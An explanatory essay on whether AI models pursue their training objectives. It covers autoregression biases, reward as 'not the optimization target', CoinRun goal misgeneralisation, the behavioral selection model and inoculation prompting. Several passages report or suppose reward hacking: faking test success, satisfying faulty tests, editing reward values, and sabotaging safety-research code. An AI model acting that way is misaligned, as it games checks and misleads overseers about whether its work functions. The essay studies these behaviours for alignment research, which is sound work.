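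His main example is a task that does require the model to predict a particular token. In a text with lines of limited width, the model has to predict where each line will break. If the limit is 50 characters and the line already has 46, a six-letter word will not fit, so the next token should be a line break. Researchers at Anthropic found in 2025 that the company's Claude model represents the number of characters so far as a position on a helix-like curve in six dimensions, and that it compares quantities by rotating such curves.

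Alexander tentatively explains the six dimensions as a compromise. Giving each possible count its own dimension would take 100 dimensions for a line of 100 characters. A single dimension would take the least space, but the model could not set its value finely enough or compare it directly with the length of the line. Nobody could have worked out this arrangement from the objective of predicting the next token, or the waves from the objective in modular addition.

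Anthropic's 2025 work on rhyme counts against the inference that a model trained to predict one token looks only one token ahead. Claude had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Its representation of "rabbit" became active before it began the second line, and it then wrote a line ending in that word. When the researchers suppressed the representation, Claude wrote a line ending in "habit" instead.

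Training a network to predict the next token can lead it to plan ahead. The loss adds up the errors at every position in a text, and in a transformer the later positions can use what the earlier ones have calculated. A calculation at the end of one line therefore lowers the total loss if it makes the rhyme in the next line easier to predict.

These findings support Alexander's claim about levels. They remove one reason for denying that Claude thinks or understands as people do, but they don't show that it does. "Next-token predictor" still accurately describes the model's output, which is one set of probabilities at a time, and the pretraining that shaped the model.

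### Traces of the objective

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) showed in *Embers of Autoregression* that a model's training objective can still help to predict its mistakes once training has produced a mechanism. Autoregression here means predicting the next word from the words before it. They call their approach teleological, and compare it to explaining an animal's abilities by the problems it had to solve. Clark's nutcrackers store thousands of seeds a year and have to find them again months later. They do better on tests of spatial memory than scrub jays, related birds that depend much less on stored seeds.

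McCoy and colleagues predicted that a language model's accuracy would depend on how probable a text is, even in tasks where probability should make no difference. One task was to decode a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is more than 100 times as common in internet text as a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded one sentence with a shift of 13 as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." When the same sentence was encoded with a shift of 12, GPT-4 decoded it as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The wrong answer has the right number of words and is fluent English.

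The table gives some of the other results for GPT-4.

| Task | Easier version | Accuracy | Harder version | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift cipher | The answer is a probable sentence | 51% | The answer is an improbable string of words | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | The answer is a probable sentence | 97% | The answer is improbable | 53% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | The commonest variety | 42% | A rare variety | 23% |
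| Encode with a shift of 13 | The input is a probable sentence | 21% | The input is improbable | 11% |

*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) traces the prediction to a Bayesian analysis. Under Bayes' rule, the probability that a sentence is the answer is proportional to its probability as ordinary text multiplied by how well it fits the coded message. Suppose a model decodes letters imperfectly, so that the right answer fits the message only 5 times as well as a fluent alternative. If the alternative is 20 times as likely as the right answer to occur in ordinary text, it becomes the more probable answer by 4 to 1. The right answer would be more probable by 100 to 1 if it were the likelier text by the same factor of 20. A program that decoded every letter perfectly would never choose the alternative, however common it was.

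The objective therefore predicts a bias that shows up when the mechanism for the task is unreliable, but not what that mechanism is. McCoy and colleagues also did not retrain a model on the same text with a different objective, so their results don't separate the effect of next-word prediction from that of practice. A model that has seen a shift of 13 much more often than other shifts might be better at it under many objectives. The separation matters less for McCoy and colleagues' purposes because they count the text and the architecture as parts of the problem a model has to solve.

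A year after testing GPT-4, the same group tested an early version of o1, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) reports that o1's accuracy on shift ciphers ranged from 47 per cent for the least probable answers to 92 per cent for the most probable. The difference between common and rare tasks had mostly disappeared, but it came back when the researchers made the tasks harder. For example, when every word in a list began with "i", o1 was better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order.

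o1 also generated many more tokens of reasoning for some rare tasks. It formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100 per cent accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9 per cent, but the second letters took far more reasoning. Someone who looked only at accuracy would have concluded that the effect was gone.

Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) provide more recent evidence of this kind in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*. They gave three small models, with between one and four billion weights, random strings of letters and asked which cipher shift had produced them. Random strings contain no evidence for any shift, so an unbiased model would give each of the 26 possible shifts a probability of about 4 per cent. All three models had clear but different preferences. The larger of two Gemma models from Google strongly favoured one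 low shift, possibly because the traditional Caesar cipher uses a shift of three.

As the Bayesian calculation shows, a preference that appears when evidence is absent need not cause errors when evidence is plentiful. The leading models are also far more capable than any of these. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) mentions an OpenAI reasoning model that solved a famous open problem in mathematics in one attempt in May 2026. The early failures are still useful evidence that pretraining influenced how the models did other tasks, but they are not a guide to what language models cannot do.

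McCoy and colleagues conclude from o1 that a teleological analysis has to include every kind of optimisation a model went through, and this applies to newer models too. Reinforcement learning rewarded o1 for correct reasoning, and o1 became much better at these tasks. But it had presumably also learned to predict text, and it still showed the effects of that training.

### What a reward does to the weights

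In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued against assuming that an agent trained by reinforcement learning wants reward. The assumption is natural because researchers often describe reinforcement learning as teaching an agent to maximise reward. In the policy-gradient update, the reward affects how the weights change, but the network ordinarily never receives it as an input.

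Suppose a developer trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press triggers an update that strengthens the computations that led to the action, such as recognising rubbish and moving the arm towards it. If the robot was not thinking about the button, the update could not have strengthened an interest in it. Turner compares reward to blue walls. If the robot always worked in a blue room, nobody would expect it to put rubbish away for the sake of blue walls, so we need a specific reason to expect it to do so for the sake of reward.

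Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. This is a stricter criterion than earning a lot of reward. A coding model that writes a program to satisfy a faulty test has found an unintended way to earn reward. To count as a reward optimiser, it would also have to do something like abandon the program when it could raise its score directly.

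Turner argues that selecting for agents that get reward doesn't show that those agents aim at reward, because training selects equally for whatever always goes with it. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches its goal, and the goal is the only red object in sight, then training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. He adds that natural selection likewise favoured inclusive fitness without producing animals that pursue it.

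Natural selection favored inclusive fitness without producing animals with that goal, so selecting for something does not always produce a system that aims at it. This is weaker evidence about how often networks aim at what they were trained for. No animal before humans could have had a concept of inclusive fitness, so selection had no such concept to turn into a goal, whereas some networks do have a concept of reward that training could turn into one.

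### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known experiment on this question used CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the agent a reward of 10 only for reaching the coin, with no other rewards. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, during training, but they moved it to a random place elsewhere in the level for the test.

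The agent still dodged the enemies and jumped over the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but behaves as if it had a different goal from the intended one. The reward function was correct, since it rewarded the agent only for getting the coin.

A simple network shows how the same reward can favour the wrong cue. Suppose the network decides whether to move right from the score

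a × coin signal + b × layout signal

where both weights start at zero. In training, the coin is always to the right and gives a signal of 1, while the layout of the level gives a stronger signal of 3. Each rewarded move to the right raises the weights in proportion to their signals, so b grows three times as fast as a. When a has reached 0.2 and b 0.6, the coin contributes 0.2 to the score and the layout contributes 1.8. If the coin is now on the left, its signal becomes −1 and the score is still 1.6, so the network moves right. Real networks are far more complicated, but there too inductive bias affects which of several equally reliable cues the network uses.

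Varying the training levels changed the outcome, even though the reward for reaching the coin was the same in every run. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the levels, the agent became much more likely to go for the coin in the test. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that spreading the coins evenly over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

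It is less clear what the misled agent was aiming at. Its training involved two networks, an actor that chose the moves and a critic that estimated how much reward was still to come. The critic's estimate was highest when the agent was at the end wall, and whether there was a coin made no discernible difference. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent went straight through and kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. So the actor had learned to move right, even though the critic had learned to give the wall a high value.

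Moving right may not even be a proximate goal. Like the warbler responding to shortening days, the actor could keep moving right without representing a destination. Langosco and colleagues define goals by behaviour. They compare a path's probability if the agent were pursuing some goal with its probability under an arbitrary rule for choosing moves. In a small grid, this gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path leading to the goal's old position was goal-directed, compared with 0.07 for a path that got stuck. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger settings, as they acknowledge, and it would not show what a network represents.

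Even so, the experiment is strong evidence that one cannot infer an agent's goal from its reward. Other games gave similar results. An agent that had learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time. Another agent earned reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training, chests were twice as common as keys, so collecting every key was useful. When keys became twice as common as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect them all, although it could use only half of them.

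### When a system does pursue reward

Turner's argument applies mainly to policy-gradient methods in which the agent does not plan with a model of the world, and he later added a note limiting it to those methods. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, objected that reward is the target for a broad range of other algorithms. *When is reward ever the optimization target* describes the exchange.

One of the clearest cases is value iteration, which keeps a table of how much reward the agent can expect from each state. If a reward of 10 is available in one place, and each step of delay reduces its value by a tenth, the algorithm gives that place a value of 10, its neighbour 9, the next place 8.1 and the one after that 7.29. At each step the agent moves to the neighbouring place with the highest value. If a developer moves the reward and runs the algorithm again, the agent goes to the new location.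 The table represents expected reward and the agent uses it to choose its moves, so it is fair to call reward its goal.

Turner accepts this for value iteration, but points out that the guarantee of finding the best policy relies on conditions that do not hold in the real world. A real-world agent cannot try every action, since some would destroy it. This is a good reason to doubt that the guarantee will apply, though an agent that plans well may be able to predict an action's reward without trying it.

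Language models raise a different difficulty for Turner's argument. Their pretraining text usually includes material about reinforcement learning, so computations about reward or graders may already help produce their actions when reinforcement learning begins. If an action is rewarded, the update can strengthen those computations along with the others that produced it. Turner noted in 2022 that he had not yet analysed models that are pretrained before reinforcement learning.

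He also noticed that varied training could favour an interest in reward. Suppose a model trains equally on 50 kinds of task, one of which is writing sonnets. A habit that helps only with sonnets gets reinforced on 2 per cent of the tasks, while an inclination to work out what the grader rewards can help with all of them. It can also help with a new kind of task, for which the model has no special habits.

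Plenty of evidence now shows that models exploit their graders. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, a model being trained on coding tasks learned tricks such as making a program exit with a success signal before the tests had run. Some models, including GLM-5.3 and one of OpenAI's, have also mentioned graders and rewards in their reasoning. These cases show that a trained network can represent the process that scores it and use that representation to choose what to do.

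A model that writes "this will get a higher reward" has not thereby shown that reward is what it ultimately wants. It may be using the phrase loosely for doing well, repeating something it read about AI, or treating reward as a means to something else. Turner's test would be more informative because it separates reward from completing the task. Developers could credibly offer a model a high reward for doing something useless or harmful and see whether it accepts. But a refusal would not rule out an interest in reward if the model suspected that accepting would lead its developers to change it.

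AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast*, written to accompany a scenario about future AI, therefore considers both that the scenario's fictional Agent-3 might aim to score highly and that it might aim at things that merely correlated with high scores during training.

### Several goals that fit one training record

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) explain why such disagreements are hard to settle. They describe a model's behaviour as the result of many cognitive patterns, which are computations that influence its actions. A pattern gains influence if it leads to actions that training rewards. They call a pattern a motivation if it favours whatever actions the model expects to bring about a certain result. They use the word only to predict behaviour, so nothing in the network has to look like a desire.

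Their example is a coding model whose reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from another model. For simplicity, the table leaves out that score and compares three possible motivations.

| Situation | Wants code that works | Wants to pass tests | Wants reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, with correct tests | Writes working code | Writes working code | Writes working code |
| Training, with a faulty test | Writes working code and fails the test | Writes code to satisfy the faulty test | Writes code to satisfy the faulty test |
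| Model can edit the number that training uses as its reward | Leaves it alone | Leaves it alone | Edits it |

If every test in training is correct and the network can't tamper with its reward, the record fits all three motivations. If some tests are faulty, the record counts against wanting working code, the motivation the developer intended, but it doesn't distinguish wanting to pass tests from wanting reward. Only a situation where the network can tamper with its reward does that, and it may never come up in training.

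A model's starting motivations matter as well as the selection that acts on them. Suppose wanting code that works starts with 90 per cent of the influence on the model's behaviour, wanting to pass tests with 9 per cent, and wanting reward with 1 per cent. Suppose also that faulty tests give the second and third motivations an advantage of 1 per cent per round over the first, which is the intended one. After 500 rounds, each of those two has grown about 145-fold relative to the intended motivation, and the shares are about 6 per cent for working code, 85 per cent for passing tests and 9 per cent for reward. Selection explains why the intended motivation lost influence, but wanting to pass tests is nine times as influential as wanting reward because it started with nine times the share.

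Real motivations are unlikely to be this separate, but Mallen and Shlegeris make the same general point by comparing their model to Bayesian inference. The reward corresponds to the evidence, and the prior is everything else that favours one motivation over another, including the effects of pretraining, a possible preference for simple motivations that work in every situation, and a possible preference for fast ones that take little reasoning. These considerations favour different motivations. A single interest in reward might be simpler than a set of habits, but the habits would be quicker to apply.

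They also expect training to stop well short of the behaviour that would earn the most reward. Many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without ever trying some tricks it would have reinforced. A motivation can therefore survive even if another would have earned more reward, just as a common RNA shape can spread before a fitter one appears.

The motivation a model ends up with affects how it behaves later. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up, argues that a model that cheats on tests because of a few habits suited to its training is unlikely to pursue reward by methods it has never used before, while a model that wants reward might do so whenever a new opportunity arose. The follow-up also acknowledges that the behavioral selection model leaves out reflection, which may matter more than selection. A person can think about what they want and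 change their mind, and much of what people want comes from their culture. If AI systems come to do the same, their training record will be an even poorer guide to their goals.

### The same behaviour under a different instruction

Developers can also affect what a model learns by changing its instructions during training while rewarding the same behaviour, a method called inoculation prompting. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model on answers that were all in Spanish and capital letters, with an added instruction that it always speaks Spanish. When they later removed the instruction, the model still wrote in capitals but answered in English.

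Anthropic's coding experiment applied the same idea to reinforcement learning. The model that had learned to cheat on its tests also began to misbehave in unrelated ways, such as sabotaging code meant for safety research. The researchers then repeated the training, but told the model in the prompt that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still learned to cheat on nearly every task, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared.

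Both runs rewarded cheating, and the model cheated in both, but only one run's instructions permitted it. Without permission, a model has to disregard what its developers presumably want in order to cheat, so the reward can strengthen a general tendency to disregard their wishes. With permission, a model can cheat while following instructions, so the reward puts no pressure on it to become less obedient. Mallen and Shlegeris describe this as changing the intended behaviour to match what training rewards, so that the model is more likely to keep following instructions.

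The policy-gradient update suggests a further reason. When a single weight sets the log odds of cheating, a rewarded instance of cheating pushes that weight up in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model would cheat. The weight therefore changes less when the instruction has already made cheating likely. If the instruction raises p from 0.1 to 0.9, then 1 − p falls from 0.9 to 0.1, and the push is nine times smaller.

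These experiments show that the objective and the rewarded behaviour are not enough to predict how a model will behave elsewhere. One also has to know what else was in the input and which computations produced the behaviour. The experiments do not show that the two coding models had different goals in the strict sense. The model that had permission may only have learned to cheat when told that cheating is acceptable, in which case a similar instruction from a user could make it cheat again.

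Researchers can still rule out some goals from the training objective. A coding model whose only goal was to write poetry would earn little reward, unless it wrote good code as a means to an end, and training would probably change it. When several goals would have earned about the same reward, researchers can't tell from the objective which one the network has. They have to examine the network itself, or put it in a situation where those goals would lead to different actions, as Langosco and colleagues did when they moved the coin.
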